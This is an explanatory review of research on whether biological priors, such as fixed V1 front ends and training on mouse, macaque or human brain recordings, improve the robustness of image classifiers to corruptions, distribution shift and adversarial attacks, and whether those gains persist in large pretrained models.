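# Do biological priors still make large pretrained vision models more robust?

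## What the question is and how a gain is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as goldfish or school bus. Almost all classifiers today are neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions whose parameters, or weights, are numbers learned from training examples. They do well on pictures that resemble those examples, but their accuracy can fall steeply when a picture is grainy or blurry, is a drawing rather than a photograph, or has had its pixels altered on purpose to cause an error. Robustness is a classifier's ability to stay accurate under these changes, most of which people handle without effort.

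One remedy is to copy something from biological vision into the network. Since 2019 several groups have done this and reported more robust classifiers, mostly with small networks and with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Vision models have since grown much larger, and the largest now learn from more than a billion images. Some of them are far more robust than the networks of 2019 without any added biology. It is therefore unclear whether these biological additions still improve such models or only made up for a shortage of data.

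### What researchers borrow from biology

A biological prior is a constraint from biology placed on a model. It can apply to the architecture, the training signal or the order of the training images.

Imitating early visual processing builds the biological constraint into the network's architecture. In primates, visual signals pass from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1. A front end is a first processing stage that imitates one or more of these structures, and the trainable network behind it is the back end. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known example, VOneNet, in which a fixed model of V1 feeds an ordinary network.

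A loss on neural recordings puts the constraint in the training signal. Training a network means lowering a loss, a number that measures its error. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at natural images, and gave the loss a second term:

L = L_task + α · L_similarity

Here L_task is the usual classification error. L_similarity grows as the similarity between two images in the network's features moves away from their similarity in the mouse recordings, and α sets the weight of this term. Training a network on both losses together is called neural regularization. Neural fine-tuning instead applies a brain-based loss after the network's main training, so it is more practical for models that are too expensive to train twice.

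The remaining kind of prior changes what input the network receives and when, without changing the architecture or loss. Newborns have poor acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) degraded the training images to match these limits, then gradually improved them to follow human visual development from birth to age 25.

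### The networks that receive the prior

Most of the early results come from convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a unit in an early layer responds only to a small neighbourhood. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together (locality) and that an object that moves produces the same response in its new place (translation equivariance), so the network need not learn them from data. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is the usual test subject.

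The vision transformer (ViT), described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), has much less built in. It cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches of side P, which gives N = HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224 × 224 image and 16-pixel patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, then applies self-attention, which computes a weight for every pair of patches and replaces each patch's numbers with a weighted sum over all patches. Opposite corners of the image can therefore interact from the first layer. Apart from the initial cut, almost nothing in the architecture specifies which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this.

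This learning takes data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their vision transformers (ViTs) were a few points less accurate than ResNets of similar size when trained only on ImageNet. On subsets of JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 303 million images, a small ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50 when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when both were trained on 90 million or more.

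A web-scale pretrained model is one that learned from hundreds of millions of images or more before anyone adapted it to a particular task. CLIP, the subject of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million images paired with text. *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a model trained by self-supervision, which needs no human labels. The largest version of DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision models on ultrasound images. Most early work on biological priors used ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has less than a thousandth as many images as DINOv3's training set.

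### Three tests of robustness

Common corruptions are the kinds of image damage that cameras, weather and file compression cause. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard dataset, ImageNet-C. It contains ImageNet's test photographs altered by 15 types of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity. The usual score is the mean accuracy over all 75 versions.

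In a natural distribution shift nobody has damaged the images; they simply come from somewhere else. Five datasets recur, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) averages over exactly these:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the collection of ImageNet's test set.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches.
- ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

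A large gain on ImageNet-A may reflect little more than a small improvement in ImageNet accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that once a model is more accurate than ResNet-50, each further percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

An adversarial attack is a small change to the image that someone computes to make a particular model err. The common method, projected gradient descent, works out which direction of change in the pixels raises the model's loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the result back inside a fixed budget, and repeats. The budget limits the size of the change, and there are several ways to measure size. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Dapello and colleagues used these:

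| Norm | What it limits | Weaker and stronger budget |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any single value | 1/1020 and 1/255 |
| L2 | the square root of the summed squared changes | 0.15 and 0.6 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 40 and 160 |

An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness per colour, so an L∞ budget of 1/255 lets the attack shift every value by one level. An L1 budget of 40 lets it shift all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by about a fifteenth of a level each, or change just 40 values from black to full brightness. A defence that works against one of these attacks may not work against the other. Accuracy under attack can also overstate robustness. If the attack cannot obtain useful gradients from the model, it fails and the model looks robust, even though a better attack would succeed. This problem, called gradient masking, is a particular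 concern for models with internal random noise, such as VOneNet.

Averaging the three tests into one score would be misleading, because success on one is a poor guide to success on the others. In experiments by Dapello and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 scored 16.4% under attack and 38.8% on corruptions. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, raised accuracy under attack to 52.3% but lowered accuracy on corruptions to 32.3%. A method designed for corruptions raised accuracy on them to 52.6% but left accuracy under attack almost unchanged, at 17.3%. Robustness to these artificial changes also predicts little about robustness to natural shift. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models to see whether those with unusual robustness to artificial changes also did unusually well on ImageNetV2. The correlation was weak for corruptions (0.24) and essentially absent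 for attacks (−0.05).

An average can therefore rise because of a single component. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) extended VOneNet with a model of the retina and thalamus and reported a gain of 9.3 points on a combined score. The gain was 20.0 points under attack, 4.8 on what they call domain shift and 2.8 on corruptions. The domain-shift score also combines different kinds of data. Two of its five datasets are ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The other three are ImageNet pictures that software has turned into cartoons, drawings or images with an unrelated texture, which Taori and colleagues would class as synthetic.

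### The marginal gain

Let R be a model's accuracy on one of these tests. The marginal gain of a prior is

G = R(baseline + prior) − R(baseline)

where the two models have the same training data, the same training method and, as nearly as possible, the same size. Taori and colleagues use the same difference under the name relative robustness. They add a check for a confounder, because a model that is more accurate on clean images is usually more accurate on shifted ones too. Their effective robustness is

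ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β the shifted accuracy that one would expect from acc₁, given the trend across ordinary models. A positive ρ means that the model beats the trend. This alone is no reason to use it. On a test of consistency across video frames, adversarially trained models beat the trend by 6.7 points on average, yet the ResNet-50s among them scored 8.5 points lower than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training. They were robust for their accuracy, and their accuracy was poor. The marginal gain catches this, and it is the quantity that matters to someone who must choose a model.

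A prior "still adds" something if G stays above zero as the baseline gets more data, more parameters or better training. G may shrink along the way. An invented example, with accuracy on corrupted images, shows why a single comparison cannot settle the matter:

| Baseline | Without the prior | With the prior | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ImageNet | 40% | 48% | +8 points |
| Large network, web-scale data | 75% | 75% | 0 |

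Suppose that the prior is a front end that filters out fine-grained noise. It helps the small network, which was trained on few noisy images and has not learned to ignore the noise. The large network was trained on millions of noisy images and has already learned its own filter. A paper that reports only the small network's result, in the top row, is correct and could easily be replicated, but it gives no reason to add the front end to the large network.

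Researchers leave the bottom right cell empty most often. Instead, they commonly compare a small model that has the prior with large models that lack it. Lu and colleagues, for instance, compared their ResNet-50 with models that had orders of magnitude more data and parameters. A win in that comparison is impressive and may matter a lot to anyone short of data or computing power. But it shows that the prior can replace scale on a given test, and leaves open whether the prior adds anything to scale. To fill the cell properly, researchers would need to pretrain a web-scale model twice, once with the prior and once without. Where only fine-tuning is feasible, the fair baseline is the same model after the same amount of fine-tuning without the prior.

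Gains in percentage points also need careful interpretation when baseline accuracy is high. Raising accuracy from 40% to 48% removes 8 of every 60 errors. Removing the same proportion of errors at 75% accuracy adds only about 3 points, so a gain that falls from 8 points to 3 has not necessarily weakened.

Piper and colleagues ran a full two-by-two comparison for one kind of stronger baseline, better training. They trained ResNet-50 with and without their front end, both with and without PRIME, a method that randomly transforms the training images. PRIME cut the front end's gain on corruptions from 2.8 points to 0.6 and its gain on domain shift from 4.8 to 1.4. The gains also shrank as a share of the remaining errors. On corruptions, the front end removed 4.6% of the errors without PRIME and 1.3% with it. The gain under attack fell proportionally much less, from 20.0 points to 16.4. The network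 and dataset stayed the same throughout, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of more data or more parameters.

### Two expectations about scale

There is a good case that the gains should fade as training data grows, because a prior supplies what a model would otherwise learn from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", an inductive bias being any built-in assumption that steers learning, and the idea has since reached textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In a close analogue of adding a front end, they placed convolutional layers before the transformer. This helped slightly at small computing budgets but made no difference for larger models, which surprised them because they had thought local processing might help at any size. Similarly, *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves for Small and Limited Data Vision Transformers*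 (2026) reports that another built-in spatial assumption gave larger models only marginal gains in pretraining, but substantial gains when they had little data for fine-tuning. Both results concern accuracy on ordinary images, and both priors come from engineering rather than measurements of a brain, so they support the expectation only by analogy. On robustness itself, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traces CLIP's robustness to natural shift almost entirely to its training images.

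The opposing view is that a prior can supply information that natural images lack, so adding more images would not replace it. Adversarial attacks are the clearest candidate, because their perturbations are computed against a specific network and even a billion photographs may contain no information about them. Sharp photographs also don't record how an infant's sight slowly improves or which images a visual cortex treats as alike. Lu and colleagues take this view, arguing that robustness depends on how a model learns, "not merely how much it learns". Piper and colleagues also cite earlier findings that resemblance to the primate visual cortex levels off as models grow. This is relevant, but a model can keep becoming more robust after it stops becoming more brain-like. Firmer support comes from evidence that more data does not always improve robustness. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-101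 trained on 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains, and on ImageNetV2 it fell slightly below the trend for ordinary models.

The weak point of this second view is that engineers can also design training that teaches a model what photographs don't. In the tests of Piper and colleagues, adversarial training with no biology gave a ResNet-50 an accuracy of 31.3% under attack, against 28.3% for their front end, although its accuracy on clean images was much lower (62.4% against 70.4%). A prior could thus remain useful however many photographs a model is trained on, and still lose most of its value to a better training method. Each of the two expectations may also be right about a different test. The PRIME figures suggest this, since little of the gain on corruptions remained but most of the gain under attack did.

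## Training small networks to match neural recordings

Animals can recognize objects in fog or poor light, presumably because their brains represent images in a way that such conditions don't disrupt. A network that learns to represent images similarly might also become more robust, even if nobody knows which property of the visual cortex is responsible. Networks trained with recordings from mice and macaques, and later with brain scans of people, usually became more robust than the same networks trained without brain data. It is harder to establish that the brain data were the reason, because part of the benefit also appeared when researchers scrambled the recordings or replaced them with something computed from the images alone.

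### From mouse neurons to a training loss

Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 grayscale ImageNet pictures, each for half a second, and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. They showed 100 of the pictures ten times each, to find out how reliably each neuron responded, and the other 5,000 only once. They weighted each neuron's response by its ratio of signal to noise, subtracted the mean response over all pictures, and rescaled the result to length one. This gives a vector e_i for each picture i, and the similarity of two pictures is

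S_ij = e_i · e_j

which runs from −1 to 1. Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so similarities from single showings were noisy. Their correlation with the similarities from repeated showings was only 0.39. The group therefore trained a three-layer network to predict the neurons' responses from the picture, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. Similarities computed from these predictions had a correlation of 0.73, and the average over eight recording sessions became the training target.

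The classifier was ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Its task was a grayscale version of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes. Each training step combined a batch of these photographs, which gave the classification loss, with a batch of picture pairs from the mouse experiment, which gave the similarity loss:

L_similarity = [arctanh(S_ij^CNN) − arctanh(S_ij^neural)]²

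The function arctanh stretches the interval from −1 to 1 over the whole number line, so a mismatch counts for more when two pictures are very similar or very dissimilar. S^CNN is a weighted average of the similarities in five of the network's layers, with weights learned during training. Almost all the weight went to a single layer, usually an early one.

With the strongest random noise added to the test images, accuracy was about 50% for the network trained with the mouse data and about 20% for the one trained without it. Training with the mouse data slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. For adversarial attacks, Li and colleagues measured the smallest change to an image that made the network misclassify it, and took the median over 1,000 images. A larger median means a more robust network.

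| Target of the added loss | Median change, L∞ | Median change, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Random similarity matrix | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Features of VGG19, another trained network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data gave the best result under both norms, but the gain was much smaller than that from adversarial training, for which the group cited an L∞ value of 0.029. The group thought gradient masking was unlikely because attacks that limit the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm) worked equally well on all its models. However, a figure caption in the same supplement lists L0 among the norms under which the mouse data helped, so this argument may not hold.

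### Monkey recordings and two other losses

Mice see poorly compared with primates, and macaques are closer to humans. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed 24,075 grayscale pictures. They trained a network both to classify images and to predict the neurons' responses directly. Li and colleagues had rejected direct prediction as too loose a constraint, because the final layer that reads out the predictions can compensate for large distortions in the network's features.

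The group trained a version of VGG-19 to classify images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, all shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, and to match neural responses. The two tasks shared only the early layers. As in the mouse experiment, the group first fitted a separate network to the recordings and used its predicted responses as the target, so they could generate responses to every Tiny ImageNet image.

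They tested 14 of the 15 standard corruptions, divided accuracy on each by that of a baseline, an ordinary VGG-19, and averaged the ratios. The network trained with monkey data averaged 118%, or 109% when it learned from the recorded responses instead of the predicted ones. It did better than the baseline on nine corruptions, mostly noise, blur and digital damage, and showed no gain on weather. The ratio makes the improvement look larger than it was. The baseline classified only 49.3% of clean images correctly, so on a corruption with a ratio of 118%, the gain was less than nine percentage points. With monkey data, accuracy on clean images fell to 46.3%.

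A further experiment showed that this training method can transfer robustness from one network to another. Safarani and colleagues trained the early layers of a network on corrupted images, used it to simulate V1 responses to clean images, and trained a new network on those responses. The new network was nearly as robust as the first in most cases, although its own training included no corrupted images. The method could therefore have produced more than the modest gain seen with the monkey recordings if the target had been more robust or the recordings better.

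Safarani and colleagues did not test their networks with adversarial attacks. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) later did, using an attack that searches for the smallest image change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Training with monkey data raised the average size of that change from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255. Training a ResNet18 with mouse data raised it from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255. The two networks had different architectures and tasks, so these figures don't show that mouse data improves robustness more than monkey data.

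Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, saw a different problem with matching similarities. The method forces an entire layer to resemble a small sample of neurons, some of them unreliable. They used deep canonical correlation analysis (deep CCA) instead, which passes the network's features and the neural recordings through two small networks and rewards correlation between the outputs. With C pairs of outputs and correlations ρ₁ to ρ_C, the combined loss is

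L = (1 − λ) · L_classification − λ · (ρ₁ + … + ρ_C) / C

where λ sets the weight of the neural data. The small networks can ignore noisy neurons as well as features that have no counterpart in the recordings.

Pirlot and colleagues used V1 recordings from three anaesthetized macaques, with about 100 neurons in each of ten sessions and 956 images, some of them simple gratings. Their classifier was CORnet-Z, which has one convolutional layer for each of four visual areas. Training it to match the recordings raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.4% to 52.3%. It also helped the network resist weak and moderate attacks, but not strong ones. This is the weakest adversarial evidence of the three monkey and mouse experiments, because the only attack tested was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step. A network can withstand FGSM and still fail under an attack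 that takes many small steps.

### What remains when the recordings are shuffled

An added loss can help for reasons that have nothing to do with the brain. It may, for example, act as noise, or stop the network from fitting the classification data too closely. All three groups therefore repeated their training with a scrambled target. In the simplest version the responses are real but belong to the wrong images. The marginal gain then splits into two parts:

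G = [R(shuffled) − R(none)] + [R(matched) − R(shuffled)]

Comparing training on shuffled neural responses with training on none shows the effect of adding any extra target, while comparing matched with shuffled responses shows the effect of pairing each response with the image that produced it.

In the mouse experiment, the random matrix alone produced about half of the gain under attack. The median L2 change rose from 0.09 to 0.11 with the random matrix and to 0.13 with the mouse data. In Safarani and colleagues' experiment, shuffled responses gave a corruption score of 98%, slightly worse than no neural data, so the whole gain depended on matching the responses to the correct images. Shuffling also lowered clean accuracy further, to 44.7%, which may explain part of the difference.

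Pirlot and colleagues found that almost none of the five-point improvement in ordinary accuracy depended on what the monkeys' neurons had encoded about particular images. Their best networks with shuffled and matched data came within 0.4 points of each other, and random numbers from a normal distribution worked nearly as well. Matched data did have an advantage under attack, so the researchers concluded that the brain's detailed representations protect the network. A comparison in their supplement weakens this conclusion, because the random numbers overtook the real recordings at higher attack strengths.

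Shuffling is a necessary control that removes all information about the images from the target. If matched data do better than shuffled data, the target must carry information about the images, but that information could in principle come from any source. Only a target that also depends on the images but is not derived from a brain can test whether the source matters. The VGG19 features in the mouse experiment were such a target, and they helped less than the mouse data. However, they are one alternative among many, and a much simpler one later did as well as the mouse data.

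### Later visual areas and human brain scans

V1 is the first cortical stage of vision. It feeds the ventral stream, a sequence of areas that supports object recognition and ends in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. In 2019, Li and colleagues conjectured that later areas would make networks more robust than V1 did.

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) used recordings from macaque IT to fine-tune CORnet-S, a more elaborate relative of CORnet-Z, as they describe in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. Their loss used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two similarity matrices as wholes. For matrices K and M, after centring,

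CKA(K, M) = ⟨K, M⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖M‖)

where ⟨K, M⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A value of 1 means that the matrices are identical up to scale. The fine-tuned networks were more robust to attacks and agreed better with human choices. Both improvements carried over to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of object that were absent from the IT recordings. This is a serious restriction for a general classifier, which has to recognize a thousand classes or more. It may mean that the network learned something about the recorded objects and no general way of seeing. The group drew the more hopeful conclusion that the field needs larger neural datasets.

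A high CKA score on its own is poor evidence that a network has become more brain-like. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the standard version gave ResNet18 and CORnet-S high alignment even with random matrices. With shuffled brain data, the score rose from layer to layer just as it did with the real data. A corrected version gave zero for both the random matrices and the shuffled data, and a small positive value for unshuffled brain scans. This bias does not cast doubt on gains in robustness, which researchers measure separately.

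Learning from the brain makes sense only if the brain's representation is more robust than those engineers can already produce, which is open to doubt.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a way to find small image changes that disturb individual recording sites in macaque IT, and concludes that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as those sites. If so, training a network to match individual IT neurons would make it no more robust than adversarial training does. The whole animal's robustness would then have to come from something else, perhaps the way many neurons act together.

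In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared areas of the human ventral stream by training seven copies of ResNet18 on ImageNet, each with targets from a different area. The targets were again the outputs of networks that the group had fitted to brain scans. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and so measures the pooled activity of many neurons.

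Networks trained to match later areas of the stream were generally more robust to attack. V1 and the next area, V2, helped about equally, V4 helped more, three areas beyond V4 helped still more, and the temporal-occipital area (TO) helped most. The order was the same under four other attacks, including AutoAttack, a demanding standard test. It also held when the group froze the networks and used their features to write image captions. Networks with targets from later areas relied more on shape than on texture when the two conflicted, as people do. Networks smoothed with weight decay, a conventional penalty on large weights, did not reach the same shape bias.

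Of the four control networks, one had no neural target, one had targets from an untrained predictor, and two had V1 or TO responses to the wrong image. All four were about equally vulnerable, so an extra loss or brain-like noise can't explain the gains.

Every area guided the same layer, the last one before classification, which complicates the comparison between areas. A target from V1, which responds to edges and other simple features, fits poorly there, whereas one from TO is closer to what the layer has to compute anyway. This difference in fit could partly explain the rising order. No control network had targets from another artificial network that represents objects, so the experiment cannot separate effects specific to the human brain from those that any good high-level description of the image would produce. The main attack results also divide each network's accuracy by its own accuracy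 on clean images, which makes a network that has lost clean accuracy look more robust.

### Replacing the neurons with pixels

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) re-examined the similarity matrix from the mouse experiment. They computed a second matrix directly from the pictures by comparing their pixel values, and the two matrices had a correlation of 0.83. Pictures that produced similar responses in the mouse cortex were largely those with similar pixels.

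Using the pixel similarities as the training target gave some protection against random noise and one type of attack, but not against attacks transferred from another network. The group then simplified the target further:

- 1 if the pixel similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.8
- −1 if it is below minus the threshold
- 0 otherwise

This target makes the network treat near-identical pictures as the same and all other pairs as unrelated. It needs no recordings, and as few as 100 pictures gave a useful gain. With the same ResNet18 and the same grayscale CIFAR-10 task, it worked as well as the mouse data against random noise and the boundary attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the network's decision. Neither helped against SimBA, an attack that changes one component of the image at a time and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence.

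The resemblance in both success and failure is good evidence, but not proof, that the mouse data worked largely through low-level image similarity, because two methods can produce similar scores in different ways. Attias and colleagues also tested only black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a network but has no access to its gradients. They ran most of the boundary attacks for just 50 steps, and a longer search usually finds smaller changes. Stronger attacks might still reveal a difference between the two targets. The result also applies only to mouse V1. Pixel similarity is a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same kind of object, so it is unlikely to replace recordings from TO or IT.

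### Do these networks just ignore fine detail?

The thresholded pixel target helped most against high-frequency corruptions, which suggests that the whole effect comes from networks relying more on low spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, while high frequencies carry fine texture and most random noise, so a network that relies on low frequencies would lose little when noise or an attack disturbs the fine detail.

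The 2023 paper by Li and colleagues supports this account for mouse data. Gains on corrupted images were largest for the three noise types, whose power lies at high frequencies. Li and colleagues also combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another and varied the cutoff between them. The ordinary network switched from the high-frequency image's class to the low-frequency image's class when the cutoff reached 0.528 of the maximum frequency. The network trained with mouse data switched at 0.371, so it needed less of the low-frequency image to choose that image's class. Monkey data produced a smaller shift, from 0.426 to 0.376. Analysis of the attacks also supported the account for the mouse network, but for the monkey network the difference was well within the variation between images.

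Li and colleagues then added a fixed blur before an ordinary ResNet18 and found that this too made it more robust to attacks and corruptions. Robust networks that other groups had trained without brain data also favoured low frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* adds that robust networks' preferred frequencies are closer to those of macaque V1 than ordinary networks' are. These results link a preference for low frequencies to robustness, but they don't establish that neural data improve robustness mainly by inducing that preference.

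Safarani and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt that frequency preference was the full explanation. They reconstructed noisy images from each network's features, capping total contrast so that the reconstruction had to favour whatever the features were most sensitive to. They also filtered the original noisy image to give it the same frequency content as the reconstruction. If the monkey data had only changed the network's frequency preference, the two images should have looked alike. But the filtered one had more background noise and weaker edges, though this was judged mostly by eye.

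Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, ran a more direct test on the networks trained with human fMRI. They measured reliance on two frequency bands, one below 3.5 cycles per image and the other the "human channel" from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people need to recognize objects. Across the seven guided networks and four controls, more robust networks relied more on both bands, with rank correlations of 0.87 for the low band and 0.98 for the human channel.

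The group then tried to produce the robustness by changing the frequency preference alone. They trained new networks with 30% or 50% of the images altered to scramble all frequencies outside one band. The networks measurably came to rely more on the intended band. Relying on the human channel made them less robust, and a stronger bias did more harm. A bias towards low frequencies helped slightly or not at all, although it shifted the networks' preferences much further than the fMRI data had. Training for both bands together also left the networks less robust than the baseline. None of these networks matched the brain's pattern of similarities as closely as the fMRI-guided ones did.

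The correlation of 0.98 was thus poor evidence of causation. Shao and colleagues concluded that the frequency preference is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. They suggest that robustness depends on how the representations of different categories are arranged relative to one another, with compact groups that are easy to separate. This is plausible, and they cite earlier work in which coarse features of that arrangement were enough to reproduce the benefit qualitatively, but the 2026 experiments do not test it. Scrambling also changes the training images in ways that may harm a network for other reasons, so its failure to induce robustness doesn't fully exclude a role for frequency.

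The 2023 and 2026 results conflict less than they appear to. A blur at the front of a network also filters the test images, removing part of the attack before it reaches the trainable layers, whereas networks trained on scrambled images receive the full attack. The neural data also came from different sources. Training on mouse V1 data shifted the network strongly towards low frequencies, while training on data from later human areas made the network much more robust with only a small shift. The shift towards low frequencies may well explain most of the robustness gained from mouse V1 data but little of that gained from human TO data.

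### The size of these experiments

The three experiments on V1 show how little data was involved.

| Source of recordings | Classifier | Labelled training images | Images with recordings | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, 2019 | ResNet18 | 50,000 | 5,100 | about 8,000 per session |
| Macaque V1, 2021 | VGG-19 | 100,000 | 24,075 | 458 |
| Macaque V1, 2022 | CORnet-Z | 50,000 | 956 | about 100 per session |

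All of these experiments used convolutional networks, and none started from a model pretrained on web-scale data. Fine-tuning transformers on neural recordings came later. The most common classifier in this work, ResNet18, has about 11 million parameters, and the largest DINOv3 model has roughly 600 times as many. DINOv3 was also trained on about 70,000 times as many images as the largest of these recording sets contains.

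Within this narrow range, the evidence about scale is weak and mixed. Pirlot and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 experiment with ResNet-50, a much stronger network than CORnet-Z. The accuracy gain shrank from 4.9 percentage points to 0.5, or from about 9% of the baseline's errors to 1.5%, and weighting the neural data more heavily made the network worse than the baseline. They suspected that ResNet-50 had already learned brain-like features. This comparison covers only accuracy on clean images. For robustness to attack, Shao and colleagues found larger gains on ImageNet than on the much smaller CIFAR-100. However, they used ResNet18 in both cases and attributed the difference to CIFAR's tiny images.

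## Front ends that imitate the early visual system

It is easier to find out which biological property makes a network more robust with a hand-built front end than with training on neural recordings, because recordings combine many properties of the neurons. A front end's filters and noise are separate components, so researchers can remove one, retrain the network and measure the change in accuracy. In such experiments, they have found large gains against weak adversarial attacks and small, uneven gains on corrupted images. Much of the protection came from random noise, which engineers could add without studying a brain.

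### A fixed model of V1

Dapello and colleagues found that, among 30 networks trained on ImageNet, those whose features better predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons were also more accurate under weak attacks (r = 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks). They then replaced the first layers of a network with the VOneBlock, a model of V1 whose weights stay fixed during training, and called the resulting network a VOneNet. A small trainable layer reduces the block's 512 channels to the number the remaining layers take as input, and those layers train on ImageNet in the usual way.

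The VOneBlock first passes the image through Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel stripes that fades towards its edges, and it responds most strongly where the image contains stripes or edges of matching width and orientation. Its value at the point (x, y) is

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) · exp[−½(u²/σ₁² + v²/σ₂²)] · cos(2πfu + φ)

where u and v are the coordinates x and y after rotation to the filter's orientation, f is the spatial frequency of the stripes, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σ₁ and σ₂ set how far the patch extends across and along them. An ordinary network learns its first filters from the training images. Here, the orientation, frequency and size of each filter are random draws from distributions that neuroscientists measured in V1.

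Half of the channels then act as simple cells, which keep positive filter outputs and set negative ones to zero. The others act as complex cells, which respond to matching stripes wherever exactly they fall within the patch. A complex cell does this by combining the outputs a and b of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

C = √((a² + b²) / 2)

The last step adds noise. A real V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the animal sees the same picture, and the variance of this number is about equal to its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. The VOneBlock therefore turns a response R into

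R + √R · ε

where ε is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Beforehand, the block rescales its responses to match the average of 0.324 spikes that V1 neurons fire in 25 milliseconds. At that level the standard deviation of the noise is √0.324, or about 0.57, so a typical unit carries more noise than signal. The noise stays on during both training and testing.

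Accuracy under attack was 51.1% with ResNet-50 as the back end, compared with 16.4% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training reached a similar 52.3%, but it requires computing attacks throughout training. Accuracy on corruptions rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. Dapello and colleagues report a gain of 18 points across both kinds of perturbation, which averages a gain of 34.7 points under attack and 1.2 points on corruptions.

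The small overall gain on corruptions also combines large gains and losses. Accuracy on pixelated images rose from 47.0% to 63.3%, but accuracy on foggy ones fell from 43.6% to 30.1%. Without the noise, accuracy on foggy images was 12 points higher, so the noise explains most of this loss. Fog lowers contrast, which weakens the filters' responses. For a response R, the signal-to-noise ratio is R/√R = √R, so the noise affects faint images most.

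### How much the noise contributes

Dapello and colleagues altered the VOneBlock in six ways and retrained the network each time. The table gives the changes in percentage points relative to the complete VOneNet.

| Component removed | Clean images | Under attack | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured filter distributions | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| High-frequency filters | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
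| Low-frequency filters | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| Noise | +2.6 | −30.6 | +1.5 |

Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack to about 20.5%, only four points above the ordinary ResNet-50, so the V1 filters alone give little protection. Adding the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total gain. Noise and V1 filters help more together than their separate gains would suggest, but these experiments did not establish why.

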